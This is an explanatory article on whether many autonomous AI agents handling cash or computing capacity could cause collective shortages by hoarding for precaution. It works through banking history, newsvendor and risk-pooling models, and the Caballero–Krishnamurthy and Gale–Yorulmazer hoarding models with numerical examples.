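# Collective scarcity from precautionary hoarding by many AI agents

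## Buffers, hoarding and shortages

Precautionary hoarding happens when many holders of a scarce resource each keep more of it in reserve than they would if they could count on one another. Economists know it mainly from banking. On one account of the crisis that began in August 2007, banks held on to cash that they would ordinarily have lent to each other, and so caused the shortage they feared. AI agents are programs that take actions for a person or a firm as well as answering questions. If many similar agents each take a sensible precaution, they might together cause a shortage that neither they nor their owners intended. Nobody has documented a case so far. The concern rests on an argument, the record of the banks, and some experiments in simulated settings.

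Suppose ten thousand companies let AI agents manage their cash from day to day. Each agent pays suppliers, lends out whatever is left overnight, and has a standing instruction never to miss a payroll. One morning a well-known lender announces that it will repay some customers late. Every agent sees the news and decides to keep three more days of expenses in the bank and lend that much less. For a single company, this precaution costs a little interest and reduces the risk of running out of cash. But firms that relied on borrowing the money overnight now find less of it available, and an agent that has more trouble borrowing has a new reason to hold more cash. The same could happen with cloud computing, where agents would reserve servers they may never use, or with spare parts, where they would place bigger orders.

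The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, has warned that treasury agents, which manage companies' cash, could fall into herd behavior if they share similar models and objectives, according to PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026). This concern is broader than hoarding, since agents that all lent too freely would also be herding. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Help Treasurers Move Faster* (2026) describes these agents as only beginning to handle time-sensitive decisions autonomously.

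An agent with authority over a budget can commit money or capacity without a person approving each transaction, so it also influences how much stays unspent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists routine work that such agents could partly take over, including sweeping up idle balances and responding when cash runs low. It adds that owners must limit the agents' permissions carefully, because a manipulated or misconfigured agent can move real assets quickly. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment system in which the owner registers a mandate that limits the size of each payment, the total the agent may spend in a set period, and whom it may pay. It is hard to tell how much money agents already handle. *AgentBank* notes that x402, a protocol for payments by software, recorded 136.7 million settlements in 280 days on one blockchain, but that most of these were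 fictitious or internal to a single operator.

### How banks get by on a small stock of money

Banks pay each other from accounts at the central bank, and the balances in those accounts are called reserves. Acharya and Merrouche (2011), in *Precautionary Hoarding of Liquidity and Inter-Bank Markets*, compare them to a bank's own checking account. Duffie (2026), in *The Payment System Puts a Floor on the Fed’s Balance Sheet*, gives an example in which a company called Alpha pays $8 billion to a company called Beta, which uses a different bank. Alpha's bank starts with $100 billion in reserves and Beta's bank with $50 billion. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lowers the balance of Alpha's bank to $92 billion and raises that of Beta's bank to $58 billion. Beta's bank then credits Beta.

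The two banks together hold $150 billion before and after. Keister and McAndrews (2009) explain in *Why Are Banks Holding So Many Excess Reserves?* that this holds generally. A single bank can shed reserves by lending them or buying something, but the money lands in another bank's account, and the central bank's actions almost entirely determine changes in the total. A bank that decides to keep more therefore leaves less for the others, unless the central bank makes up the difference.

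No bank knows in the morning exactly what its customers will pay out by evening. It can hold enough reserves for its worst day, and the Cleveland Fed (2015), one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, compares these spare reserves to the cash a household sets aside for emergencies. In the years when reserves earned no interest, holding them meant giving up interest. Alternatively, a bank can hold enough for an ordinary day and borrow on bad days, which is cheaper. It can do this in the interbank market, where banks lend each other central bank money, often overnight. This works especially well for payments because money that leaves one bank arrives at another, so one bank's shortfall tends to come with a surplus elsewhere.

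Before the 2008 crisis, US banks settled their payments with total reserves of about $10 billion. Garratt, Martin and McAndrews (2014), in *Turnover in Fedwire Funds Has Dropped Considerably since the Crisis*, calculate that each dollar of liquidity then supported around $15 of payments. Banks could manage with so little partly because of the interbank market and partly because the Federal Reserve granted them overdrafts within the day, which funded about half of payments by value. These overdrafts were another kind of common pool. In a two-bank example, Garratt and colleagues show that the same payments need 175 units of liquidity with such a pool and 250 without it.

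AI agents with separate wallets tie up more money than agents that share one, because each owner funds a wallet for that agent's own peak demand, and the peaks mostly fall at different times. When Xiang and colleagues pooled the money in their experiments, the idle amount fell by 52 to 77 percent. The reduction is smaller when the agents' demands tend to rise together, because the shared reserve must still cover a surge that hits all of them at once.

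A bank that relies on borrowing instead of holding a buffer faces funding risk, the risk that it cannot renew its loans when they fall due. The lender bears counterparty risk, the risk that the borrower does not repay. Acharya and Merrouche report that in Britain a small bank can pay a large one for a committed line of credit, but the largest banks generally cannot insure one another without taking on too much counterparty risk, so they insure themselves. The central bank provides a backstop, which is a standing promise by a trusted party to supply the resource when agents cannot get it from each other. Banks hesitate to use it because of stigma, the fear that others will read emergency borrowing as a sign of weakness.

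Much of this describes the period before 2008. US reserves now stand at about $3 trillion, hundreds of times the earlier level. The Federal Reserve now pays interest on reserves, so banks have little reason to lend out what they do not need, and Duffie puts lending between banks in the main US market for reserves at no more than $3 billion a day. But a pool much larger than in the past can still be tight relative to what its holders want to keep. Some large banks have at times since 2018 slowed their payments to one another to conserve reserves, and short-term interest rates jumped in September 2019.

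### What counts as hoarding

A buffer is what an agent holds beyond its expected need in case it needs more. The shared pool is the total supply that a group of agents can draw on over a given period. Hoarding means holding a larger buffer than the agents would jointly choose if each could rely on the others to share. Finance papers often use the word more loosely. Ashcraft, McAndrews and Skeie (2009), in *Precautionary Reserves and the Interbank Market*, apply it to large precautionary balances that they consider entirely rational for the bank that holds them. Hoarding in the narrower sense can also be rational for the individual agent. Yorulmazer (2013), in *Uncertainty, Liquidity Hoarding, and Financial Crises*, calls hoarding a rational response that can also be a very costly form of self-insurance, because it leaves some cash in the system unused.

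A hospital's spare generator is a buffer rather than a hoard, even though it sits idle nearly all year. Hospitals in one city lose power in the same storm, so they cannot rely on a neighbor's generator, and a committee of them all would probably tell each to keep its own. The committee might well object if one hospital bought a third and a fourth generator while a clinic across town could not get any.

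The generator example also shows that a popular test of hoarding can fail when some needs are more serious than others. In *Liquidity hoarding* (Gale and Yorulmazer, 2013), holding cash is inefficient if and only if some banker still needs cash at that moment. The rule fits their model because every banker needs the same amount and going without it is equally ruinous for each. Outside the model, a hospital may be right to refuse its generator to a shop that has lost its lights. A large idle balance doesn't prove hoarding by itself either. Keister and McAndrews point out that when a central bank lends to a bank whose usual lender has withdrawn, the money ends up as surplus reserves at that lender, even though the policy has worked.

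Speculative hoarding means holding a resource to profit from others' later distress rather than to cover one's own needs. For example, a trader who corners a market buys up the supply to resell it at a high price. The trader wants the shortage, whereas the agents in the opening case would be better off without it. In practice, speculative and precautionary hoarding are hard to separate. Gale and Yorulmazer describe the two motives as closely linked, since the same cash that protects a bank next month also lets it buy assets cheaply from banks in trouble. An observer who sees only the bank's balance can't tell which motive produced it. Buyers of goods may also order more than they need because they expect the supplier to cut orders back, which is called shortage gaming.

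Overfishing is an example of over-use, which differs from hoarding. As with hoarding, each boat takes more than the fleet as a whole would choose, but the crews sell the fish and people eat them, so no idle stock remains that a better rule could release. The remedy for over-use is to consume less, while the remedy for hoarding is to get existing supply to whoever needs it. A simulation in which AI agents exhaust a common stock therefore tests their restraint, and it bears on hoarding only if the agents leave some of what they took unused.

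A shortage exists when some agents cannot get what they need at the usual price. Sometimes this happens because the pool is used up. Xiang and colleagues report that after an attack on the crypto platform KelpDAO in April 2026, borrowers held 99.87 percent of the money in one large lending pool for four days, and depositors with $1.89 billion there could not withdraw. Hoarding produces another kind of shortage, in which supply remains but its holders will not give it up.

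The extreme form is a freeze, when holders stop lending or selling at almost any price, rather than just charging more or choosing borrowers more carefully. Keister and McAndrews describe a Bank A that regularly lends $40 to a Bank B, whose customers want more loans than its deposits can fund. If Bank A refuses to renew the loan, Bank B must find $40 elsewhere or cut its customers' loans by that amount. If Bank A renews at a much higher rate, there is no freeze, but Bank B will borrow less and its customers will still lose some credit. Bank A might refuse because it doubts Bank B will repay or because it worries about its own funding, and only the second reason is precautionary.

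### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about cautious AI agents goes as follows.

1. Agents that are unsure of their future needs, or of whether they will be able to borrow, raise their buffers.
2. The shared pool cannot grow quickly enough to make up the difference.
3. Similar agents raise their buffers at about the same time.
4. The supply they hold does not return to the agents that turn out to need it.
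5. The loss from the resulting shortage is larger than the protection that the extra buffers give.

Therefore the agents need coordination, or caps, meaning upper limits on how much of the resource one agent may hold or reserve.

Part of this is arithmetic. Let $P$ be the pool, $u_i$ the amount that agent $i$ expects to use, and $b_i$ its buffer. What remains for an agent whose need outruns its own plan is

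$$P - \sum_i (u_i + b_i).$$

If each of $n$ agents raises its buffer by $d$ while $P$ stays fixed, the remainder falls by $n \times d$. This holds however wise the agents are, and once the remainder is negative, their plans cannot all succeed. The formula does not show how large $d$ is, whether $P$ stays fixed, or whether agents release their buffers when someone is in trouble.

Uncertainty plausibly makes agents cautious, and there is a good deal of evidence that it does so for banks. Whether it does so for AI agents is an open question, since a program could as easily ignore a remote risk as overinsure against it. The total pool of bank reserves is fixed almost by accounting definition, with the large exception that a central bank can create more in an afternoon. No institution can do the same for computing power, and new capacity takes time to build. In August 2026, 董's *Agentic AI新趋势*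 relayed a report that engineers inside Amazon's cloud business were waiting days for ordinary processors that they used to get within hours. Amazon replied that it could still meet the great majority of demand.

Agents have correlated needs when their needs rise together, so that one agent's spare supply cannot cover another's gap. They have correlated responses when they raise their buffers together, whether or not their needs have risen. This distinction determines whether larger buffers count as hoarding. If a failure at one cloud provider sends every firm looking for servers, sharing would help little, and larger buffers may be what the firms would have agreed on. The worrying case is when ten thousand agents react alike to a headline that changes the needs of very few of them. The argument therefore requires evidence that agents' needs do not rise together, as well as evidence that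 agents built on the same model behave alike.

Whether hoarded supply returns to those who need it depends on the market and the timing. Ashcraft and colleagues describe small US banks that keep large balances because they can hardly borrow, and that seldom trade late in the day. Reserves that reach these banks in the afternoon can become trapped there, so large banks, which can normally borrow, also have to hold precautionary balances. Ashcraft and colleagues call this contagious hoarding. In the market for computing capacity, by contrast, brokers told The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* that some AI startups had rented too much and were quietly trying to pass it on. But such releases do little to help if they come only after the holders have stopped fearing a shortage.

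Idle supply is not always wasted, but the premise people most easily take for granted is that hoarding loses more than it protects. Garratt and colleagues note that after 2008 each dollar of liquidity supported only about $4 of payments, down from $15. They welcome the change because banks with ample balances pay earlier in the day and the system copes better when one of them fails. Their reasoning depends on reserves being cheap for a central bank to create. It would not carry over to servers or vaccines, where one holder's buffer uses up something costly, and even there someone has to estimate both the loss and the protection.

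The conclusion also depends on a premise missing from the list, that the remedy does less harm than the shortage. A cap set too low would take away buffers that agents need when there is real trouble. A backstop that agents avoid because using it looks bad, or that they are too slow to use, would leave them hoarding as before.

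## How separate buffers add up to a shortage

When an agent loses confidence in borrowing, how much it adds to its buffer depends on how much it loses by holding a unit, how much it loses by going without one, and how likely it is to find a lender. The newsvendor model is a standard tool in inventory theory for this choice. It is named after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come, and who loses money on unsold papers and on customers who leave without one. The economist Francis Edgeworth used similar reasoning in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should keep against withdrawals.

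### One agent's best buffer

Suppose an agent chooses its holding $h$ in the morning, before it knows the day's need. Each unit it holds costs $c$, used or not. For cash, $c$ is the interest it gives up, and for servers it is the reservation fee. If the agent runs short, it tries to borrow and succeeds with probability $a$. For now, we assume borrowing is free. If it can't borrow, each missing unit costs $p$, for example the penalty for a late payment.

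One more unit costs $c$ for certain. It saves $p$, but only if the need turns out larger than $h$ and the agent would have failed to borrow. The agent should keep adding units until the cost equals the expected saving:

$$c = p(1-a)\,\Pr(\text{need} > h), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Pr(\text{need} > h) = \frac{c}{p(1-a)}.$$

The fraction on the right is the risk of running short that the agent should accept. It rises with the burden of holding and falls as shortfalls become more harmful. It also falls when $a$ falls, so an agent whose needs stay the same must then hold more.

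Suppose each of 100 agents has a daily need that is normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 3, so it falls between 7 and 13 on about two days in three. Let $c = 1$ and $p = 100$. An agent that expects to find a lender nine times in ten accepts a 10 percent risk of running short and holds about 13.8 units, a buffer of 3.8. If it expects no lender, it accepts a 1 percent risk and holds about 17 units, a buffer of 7. Its buffer grows by more than 80 percent even though its needs have not changed.

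An instruction never to miss a payroll amounts to a very high $p$. At $p = 10{,}000$, the same agent would hold about 21 units if it could never borrow, and about 19 even if borrowing worked nine times in ten.

Ashcraft and colleagues derive the same rule for bank reserves. A bank that holds reserves gives up the interest it could earn by lending them, while a bank that falls short faces the central bank's penalty rate and the stigma of paying it. Small banks can't borrow late in the day, so each needs enough reserves to cover its own payments. A large bank can borrow from other large banks and falls short only if they run short as a group. Small banks therefore hold more against the same payment risk. Records of about 700 US banks from September 2007 to August 2008 fit this prediction. The smallest banks borrowed on only about 5 percent of business days, and small banks held larger afternoon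 balances relative to the uncertainty in their payments. Small banks also differ from large ones in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

The agent in the example is neutral about risk and only adds up expected costs. It would hold more if it minded large losses more than in proportion to their size. Economists who study household saving usually assume that people dislike risk, and in 1990 Miles Kimball used the term "prudence" for the property that makes such people save more when their income becomes uncertain. For a prudent person, the value of an extra dollar rises more in a bad year than it falls in an equally good one, so uncertainty makes savings worth more on average. If $V(w)$ is the value of having wealth $w$, Kimball's measure of prudence is $-V'''(w)/V''(w)$.

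Carroll and Kimball (2001) prove in *Liquidity Constraints and Precautionary Saving* that a limit on borrowing can produce the same behavior even in consumers whose preferences alone would give them no reason to save against risk. A household that cannot borrow has to absorb the loss from a bad year at once instead of spreading it over many years. Households therefore save whenever they might reach the limit, even if they never do. Carroll and Kimball suggest that this may explain why so many households name precaution as their main reason for saving when relatively few report ever having been unable to borrow.

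They also find that, as an exception, a second restriction can reduce precautionary saving, because the household may already be saving so much against one danger that the other no longer matters. Similarly, an agent whose owner already requires a large reserve may hardly react when credit becomes scarce.

### What the pool can bear

The agents draw on a pool of 1,500 units. Their average use totals 1,000 units whatever they expect about borrowing, but the amount they want to hold changes with those expectations.

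| Chance of borrowing, $a$ | Accepted risk of running short | Holding per agent | All 100 agents | Left in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% | 10.0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 13.8 | 1,384 | 116 |
| 0.8 | 5% | 14.9 | 1,493 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 16.2 | 1,616 | short by 116 |
| 0 | 1% | 17.0 | 1,698 | short by 198 |

At $a = 0$ the agents want about 1,700 units in total, which is more than the pool holds. How much need goes unmet depends on how the supplier divides the pool. If it rations everyone equally, each agent gets 15 units. On an average day about five agents run short, by six units in total, while the others leave about 506 units unused. If the supplier serves agents in order of arrival, the first 88 take their full 17 units and the last 12 get almost nothing. About 115 units of need then go unmet, roughly twenty times as much as under equal rationing, although the pool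 and the agents' needs are the same.

### The same supply, shared

The agents could instead share one reserve and draw on it as needed. Eppen (1979), in *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem*, calculated the cost of a combined stock from the average need at each location, how much it varies, and how closely the needs move together. Inventory theorists call the resulting saving risk pooling, which arises because when one location is busy, another tends to be quiet.

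For $n$ identical agents with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ between any two needs, Hezarkhani, Kubiak and Hartman (2013), in *On Transshipment Games with Identical Newsvendors*, give the variance of the total as

$$n\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)\,\sigma^2.$$

If the 100 agents' needs are independent, $\rho$ is zero and their total need has a standard deviation of 30 units. A shared stock of about 1,070 units then covers everyone on 99 percent of days. Separate holdings of 17 units each use 1,700 units in total and protect the group less well. Each agent has a 1 percent chance of running short on a given day, so at least one of the 100 runs short on about 63 percent of days.

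Hezarkhani and colleagues show that when agents share stock, the best holding per agent falls as the group grows only if running out costs more than having a unit left over. If the leftover unit costs more, agents that share should each hold more, because another agent may use the surplus. Precautionary buffers are an example of the first case.

Moving units between agents may also be expensive. Fafe and Goyal (2026), in *Multi-location Newsvendor*, study warehouses that stock up before demand is known and can ship surplus to each other afterwards. Write $t$ for the cost of moving a unit and $H$ for the total stock. With the same $t$ between any two locations, the best holdings satisfy

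$$\alpha\,\Pr(\text{own need} \le h) + (1-\alpha)\,\Pr(\text{total need} \le H) = \frac{p}{p+c}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{t}{p+c}.$$

When shipping is free, only the total stock matters. When shipping a unit costs as much as a leftover unit plus an unmet need, each warehouse should stock as though it were alone. (In this version $c$ applies only to unused units, so a lone agent accepts a risk of 1 in 101 instead of 1 in 100.) In simulations on several kinds of network, the stocking rule that Fafe and Goyal propose cut average costs by 20 to 53 percent compared with independent stocking.

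For the 100 agents with independent needs, the condition gives a best total of about 1,075 if moving a unit costs 1, and 1,384 if it costs 10. The agents also hold 1,384 when they expect to be refused one time in ten, because a 10 percent chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 10. So whether a holding of 13.8 each is hoarding depends on what keeps units from moving. If moving a unit really uses up 10 in freight or paperwork, a committee of all the agents would choose the same holding. But if the only obstacle is that other agents refuse to lend, the committee would tell them to lend and to hold much less.

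### Correlated needs and correlated responses

Even a weak correlation between agents' needs makes the shared buffer much larger. With $\rho = 0.1$, the shared stock needed for 99 percent safety rises from about 1,070 to about 1,230, so the part above average use more than triples. Adding agents then helps little, because pooling removes only the risk specific to each agent. Among 10,000 agents, the shared buffer would be 0.07 units per agent if their needs were independent, but 2.2 with a correlation of 0.1, only slightly less than for 100 agents.

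With full correlation, the shared stock must be about 1,700, the same as the separate holdings combined. Sharing saves nothing because when one agent runs short, no other agent has anything to spare.

Now suppose that news of a failed lender makes all 100 agents give up on borrowing, and that equal rationing leaves each with 15 units. Each agent then has a 4.8 percent chance of running short whether needs are independent or fully correlated, so someone watching a single agent could not tell the two cases apart. With independent needs, a few agents run short while others hold hundreds of idle units. This shortage is avoidable and comes only from the agents' correlated responses. With fully correlated needs, all 100 agents run short together on about one day in 21. Better lending could not prevent that, and the agents would have agreed in advance to keep the large holdings.

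Most real cases fall in between. If shared, the pool of 1,500 would still give 99 percent safety up to a correlation of about 0.5. Correlated needs also distort the estimate of $a$. An agent may have found a lender nine times out of ten, but if its needs peak when everyone else's do, its chance of finding one on those days could be close to zero. An agent that relied on its past success in borrowing would then hold too little.

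### How caution feeds on itself

So far $a$ has been a fixed number. But an agent can borrow only what others will lend, and that depends on their own buffers. Suppose agents never lend from their buffers, so the only units available to borrow are those left in the pool.

At $a = 0.9$ the agents leave 116 units in the pool. Those that run short need about 14 on an average day, so borrowing nearly always works and the agents have reason to become more confident. At $a = 0.8$ they leave 7 units and the average shortfall is about 6, so on many days someone is refused. If they estimate the chance at less than about 0.79, they want more than the whole pool. Nothing remains to borrow, the true chance falls to zero, and each agent now wants 17 units. The same needs and supply therefore allow two equilibria, one where agents expect to be able to borrow and can, and one where they expect to be refused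 and are. Bad news that lowers their estimate from 0.9 to 0.75 is enough to move them from borrowing to refusal, even if the news is false.

Demand rises most when agents first lose confidence. A fall in $a$ from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 109 units to the agents' total demand, whereas a fall from 0.1 to zero adds about 12. With a pool of 1,700 or more there would be no tipping point, because the pool could meet the agents' full demand even when they were most pessimistic.

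Banks went through the same loop after the attacks of September 11, 2001, except that they built buffers by delaying payments instead of refusing loans. *Precautionary Demand and Liquidity in Payment Systems* (Afonso and Shin, 2008) describes how banks tried to build up cash because they had become less certain what would happen during the day. In those years a bank's cash and reserves came to about 1 percent of its daily payments, and it funded the rest from payments it received. So when one bank held back its payments, other banks didn't receive money they were counting on and held back too, and payment volumes kept falling.

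To measure the effect, Afonso and Shin simulated a network of 50 banks, matched to the large banks that make about 90 percent of payments by value on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system. Each bank normally pays out much of what it receives, but switches to a more cautious rule when its own liquidity looks poor. In one set of experiments, a rumor causes other banks to stop paying one bank. In another, one or more banks turn cautious for reasons of their own, such as discovering a fraud. Both can do sizeable damage to banks that had nothing wrong with them, and the switching affects the results more than anything else in the model. A model in which banks never switched would miss most of the spiral, so whether the result applies to other agents depends largely on whether they switch in a similar way.

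### If agents release their buffers

The feedback depends on the assumption that agents keep their buffers even after they have seen the day's need. If the world lasted only one day, an agent would have no use for the units it had left in the evening and would lend them to anyone who offered anything in return. At $a = 0.9$ the agents with spare units would have almost 400 in total, while the others would lack only 14. Every agent's need would be met, the estimate of 0.9 would turn out too pessimistic, and a hundred separate buffers would work as one shared reserve. When needs are independent, large holdings therefore cause a shortage only if the agents also refuse to lend from them.

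They have a reason to refuse if they fear they will need the unit tomorrow and a unit lent today may not be back in time. In the model of Ashcraft and colleagues, both conditions arise within a single afternoon. At 3 p.m. banks hold back reserves because more payments may come by 6 p.m., and a loan made at 3 is not repaid until the next day. After the last payments have arrived, the large banks no longer need to hold back reserves. The interest rate then drops to zero if they have more than enough between them, because they offer each other the surplus, and jumps to the penalty rate if they are short as a group.

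### If the price rises

An agent that fears a shortage tomorrow may still lend today if the price is high enough. Say it held 17 units and used 10. It has 7 left, it will receive 10 more overnight, and it expects no lender tomorrow. Lending one unit for two days would raise its expected losses tomorrow by about 1, because it would run short for lack of that unit on about 1 percent of days. Each further unit costs it more, and once it has lent all 7, the next would cost it 50. An agent that is short today would pay up to 100. Both would gain at some price in between, so in a free market agents would lend out their buffers.

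This would still be a shortage, since agents could no longer buy a unit at the usual price, but those in need would get what they needed. A freeze requires a further obstacle to trade. The lender may doubt that the borrower will repay, whatever price it offers, or the price may be fixed, as it often is for reserved computing capacity. An automated agent may also follow a reserve rule that doesn't depend on the price offered, so a higher bid would not help.

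A price spike draws units out of buffers at first, but it also gives every agent that remembers it a reason to hold more later. If borrowing always succeeds but costs $r$ per unit, the agent accepts a $c/r$ chance of running short. It holds 13.8 units at a price of 10, the same as when it expected to be refused one time in ten, and about 16.2 units at a price of 50.

### If supply expands

Another 200 units would end the shortage in the example, because each agent could have the 17 it wanted, whatever it expected of the others. But the group would then hold 630 units more than a shared reserve would need, at a cost of 630 a day. Central banks can create reserves cheaply, so the waste is small in their case. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest that a very large supply of reserves may also reduce the impact of hoarding by making banks less dependent on loans from one another.

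Increasing the total supply seems to ease the shortage only in part. In *How Abundant Are Reserves?* (2022), Afonso, Duffie and colleagues find that the payments banks send still depend heavily on the payments they receive, even after central banks greatly increased the supply of reserves. A bank with a large balance may still regard most of it as a buffer.

In the example, 200 units are enough because no agent wants more than 17, however pessimistic it is about borrowing. This limit exists because every agent knows exactly how its needs vary. Agents that are also unsure how their needs vary, and plan for the worst case they can imagine, may want far more.

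## Economic models of wasteful hoarding

Agents that plan for the worst case can waste a shared supply even when each knows exactly how likely it is to need help. Caballero and Krishnamurthy (2008), in *Collective Risk Management in a Flight to Quality Episode*, trace this waste to uncertainty about timing. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, even an unharmed bank outside New York had a reason to refuse to lend in the morning if it thought it could need cash at 4 p.m. and that other banks would need theirs earlier.

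### Planning for the worst case

In Caballero and Krishnamurthy's model, every agent starts with the same amount of cash. A first wave of shocks may leave half the agents urgently needing more, and a second wave may follow and hit the other half. Every agent knows the probability of each wave and its own total chance of being hit, but not whether it is more likely than the others to be hit in the first wave or the second. Each agent considers a range of possibilities and picks the plan with the best worst-case result, which economists call a max-min rule. They call uncertainty that people can't reduce to a probability Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

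Suppose 100 agents hold 15 units each. There is a 14 percent chance of an early wave and a 6 percent chance that a late wave follows it. Each agent then has a 10 percent chance of trouble, made up on average of 7 percent early and 3 percent late. Let the value of cash to an agent in trouble grow with the logarithm of the amount, so that each extra unit helps less than the one before, and let leftover cash be worth nothing. If early agents get $c_1$ units and late agents get $c_2$, the group does best by maximizing

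$$0.07\ln c_1 + 0.03\ln c_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad c_1 + c_2 = 30.$$

The solution gives each early agent 21 units and leaves 9 for each late one. Early agents get more because no late agents arrive in eight out of fourteen cases.

This plan looks risky to an agent that doesn't know its place in the order, because it may be late more often than the average agent. Suppose it can't rule out that its 10 percent chance of trouble is really 5 percent early and 5 percent late. With those odds, the best split is 15 units for early trouble and 15 for late. The agent is then equally well off whether trouble comes early or late, so no possible set of odds is worse than another. But it already holds 15 units, so it lends nothing.

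Any one agent could be right that it has a 5 percent chance of being late, but they can't all be right. If they were, an average of five of the 100 agents would be late. The actual average is three, because there is a 6 percent chance that 50 agents are late. The agents behave as though a late wave always followed an early one, although they all know that it follows only six times in fourteen. Caballero and Krishnamurthy call this a collective bias.

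When only the early wave comes, 50 agents hold 750 unused units while the other 50 have only 15 each. Under the sharing plan, 300 of those unused units would have gone to agents in trouble. The average loss over all outcomes is smaller, because the separate buffers help when a late wave comes. A group that shared could do equally well with about 8 percent less cash. If the agents had enough cash to meet everyone's needs in both waves, their pessimism about timing would do no harm.

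A central bank can improve on this outcome without knowing more than the agents do. Caballero and Krishnamurthy show that any agent told to maximize the group's average result would choose the same plan as the central bank. Uncertainty about who is early and who is late cancels out across the whole group. The mistake arises because each agent applies the max-min rule to its own position.

### What a promise of late help can do

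Now suppose a central bank promises 2 extra units to every agent in a late wave. The agents still want equal protection in both waves, so each agrees to lend 1 unit if it is not in the early wave. Early agents then have 16 units, and late agents have 14 of their own plus 2 from the central bank. The promise costs the central bank 100 units if the late wave comes, or 6 on average, and releases 50 units of private cash if the early wave comes, or 7 on average.

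| Arrangement | Units for an early agent | Units for a late agent | Average cost to the central bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents share | 21 | 9 | 0 |
| Agents keep separate buffers | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 units promised to late agents | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 units promised to early agents | 16 | 16 | 14 |

If the late wave followed the early one more than half the time, the promise would cost more cash than it released. It would still be worth more than the help itself, because it moves private cash to where the group needs it more. Promising the same help to early agents leaves everyone with the same 16 units but costs more than twice as much. The central bank then pays out in the more common event, and the agents respond by saving more of their own cash for the rare one. Caballero and Krishnamurthy conclude that, with many possible waves, the central bank should cover the last wave first and move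 to earlier ones only after it has fully replaced private cover for the last.

The agents will lend only if they believe the central bank's promise. Much of the promise's benefit comes from this lending. If the direct benefit of keeping the promise would not justify the expense, the central bank will be tempted to back out once the agents have lent.

An agent can make this mistake without feeling the "anxiety" that Caballero and Krishnamurthy say the promise relieves. An owner who tells an AI agent to make sure the company survives the worst plausible day has, in effect, given it a max-min objective. Strong aversion to risk is not enough to produce this kind of waste. Even a very risk-averse agent would not show the bias if it weighed outcomes by their probability and assumed its own timing was typical.

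It is less plausible that agents would be sure of the odds for the whole group but not use them to estimate their own. An agent with no information about its place in the order could reasonably assume that it is average. Agents also learn. Caballero and Krishnamurthy point out that the hedge fund Amaranth's large losses in 2006 hardly disturbed markets, because traders had learned from a similar crisis in 1998. In their model, repeated episodes reduce the uncertainty, so the bias should be worst for new kinds of shock.

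They also concede that whether the hoarding is wasteful depends on what counts as a benefit. The separate buffers are efficient if the only benefit that counts is an agent knowing in advance that it has avoided its own worst case. A program may get nothing from this reassurance, but its owner might knowingly pay for it.

### Selling assets to raise cash

Agents with accurate beliefs can also hoard if they lack the right contracts. In Caballero and Krishnamurthy's model, agents can sign a contract for every contingency, so the max-min rule is the only source of waste. Gale and Yorulmazer instead model bankers who know all the probabilities and care only about average returns, but cannot buy a contract that pays out in a shortage. A banker who runs short has to sell assets at that day's price or borrow against them on equivalent terms.

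Each banker starts with one asset and one unit of cash, and can either spend the cash at once or keep it. Each must pay out one unit of cash on day 1, 2 or 3, and a banker who cannot pay loses everything. The assets pay off on day 3, so bankers risk being unable to pay only on the first two days.

In a numerical example from their 2011 slides, Gale and Yorulmazer let the asset pay 3 and make cash worth twice as much to a banker who spends it at the start. About 86 of 100 bankers then keep their cash. The rest of the example follows from their equations if the share of bankers who must pay on a given day is equally likely to be anything from none to all. Suppose 80 of the 100 must pay on day 1. Of these, 69 have cash and 11 do not. Another 17 bankers have cash they don't need that day, so there is enough for everyone. But only 6 of the 17 sell their cash, so 5 bankers go bankrupt while 11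 units of cash sit idle.

The 11 hoarders are waiting for a better price on day 2. On day 1, a banker about to go bankrupt will give its whole asset for a unit of cash, but it has nothing more to offer. The 6 bankers who sold their cash on day 1 enter day 2 with two assets each and no cash, and they will give up both assets for one unit if they would otherwise lose everything. The price of cash on day 2 is therefore two assets with a probability of about 36 percent, one asset with 9 percent, and a third of an asset with 55 percent. The average is one asset, the same as on day 1, so a banker does equally well by selling cash or keeping it. If more bankers sold on day 1, more would enter day 2 with two assets and no cash, the average price would rise above one asset, and keeping cash would be the better choice.

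A banker who keeps its cash has both precautionary and speculative motives, but the decision is wasteful for the group. More than half the time, there is more than enough cash on day 2, and some of it could have saved a banker on day 1.

Gale and Yorulmazer test this explanation by changing two of the model's assumptions. Inefficient hoarding disappears if bankers face only one dangerous day, as in many banking models, because they have no later danger to save spare cash for. It also disappears if a bankrupt banker loses only its original asset and keeps any that it bought. Bankers with two assets then have no reason to pay more than one asset for a unit of cash, so the average price on day 2 is less than one asset, and anyone with spare cash does better by selling it on day 1.

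Insurance contracts don't solve the problem in Gale and Yorulmazer's model, which assumes that only the banker knows whether it has to pay. Suppose bankers agree in advance on a price for cash. If the market price turns out higher, a banker who promised to supply cash will claim to need it and sell it on the market instead, and if the price turns out lower, a banker who promised to buy will claim not to need any. Bankers will therefore keep only contracts set at the market price, which give them nothing they couldn't get by trading on the market.

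### Too little cash, and too much of it idle

The article's abstract on the journal's website reports "too little liquidity and inefficient hoarding," which sounds contradictory because bankers who hoard cash would seem to hold too much of it.

The 2011 version of the model resolves this by separating two decisions. Bankers keep too little cash at the start because they ignore what their creditors gain from getting paid. When the shortage comes, those with spare cash hold on to too much of it because they ignore the losses of bankers who go bankrupt for lack of it. Gale and Yorulmazer therefore find that a central bank could improve the outcome by increasing the cash in the system at the start, or by getting more of it to the market on day 1.

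The published article leaves out the creditors and concludes only that total liquidity is inefficient, without saying whether it is too high or too low. In the numerical example, the market holds 86 units of cash per 100 bankers. A planner would keep about 90 if creditors are counted and about 81 if they are not. Without creditors, then, the market holds too much cash, because hoarding raises the price of cash in a shortage, which leads more bankers to hold it. Hoarding is inefficient in both versions, but the finding of "too little liquidity" seems to depend on whether anyone outside the banks benefits when they pay.

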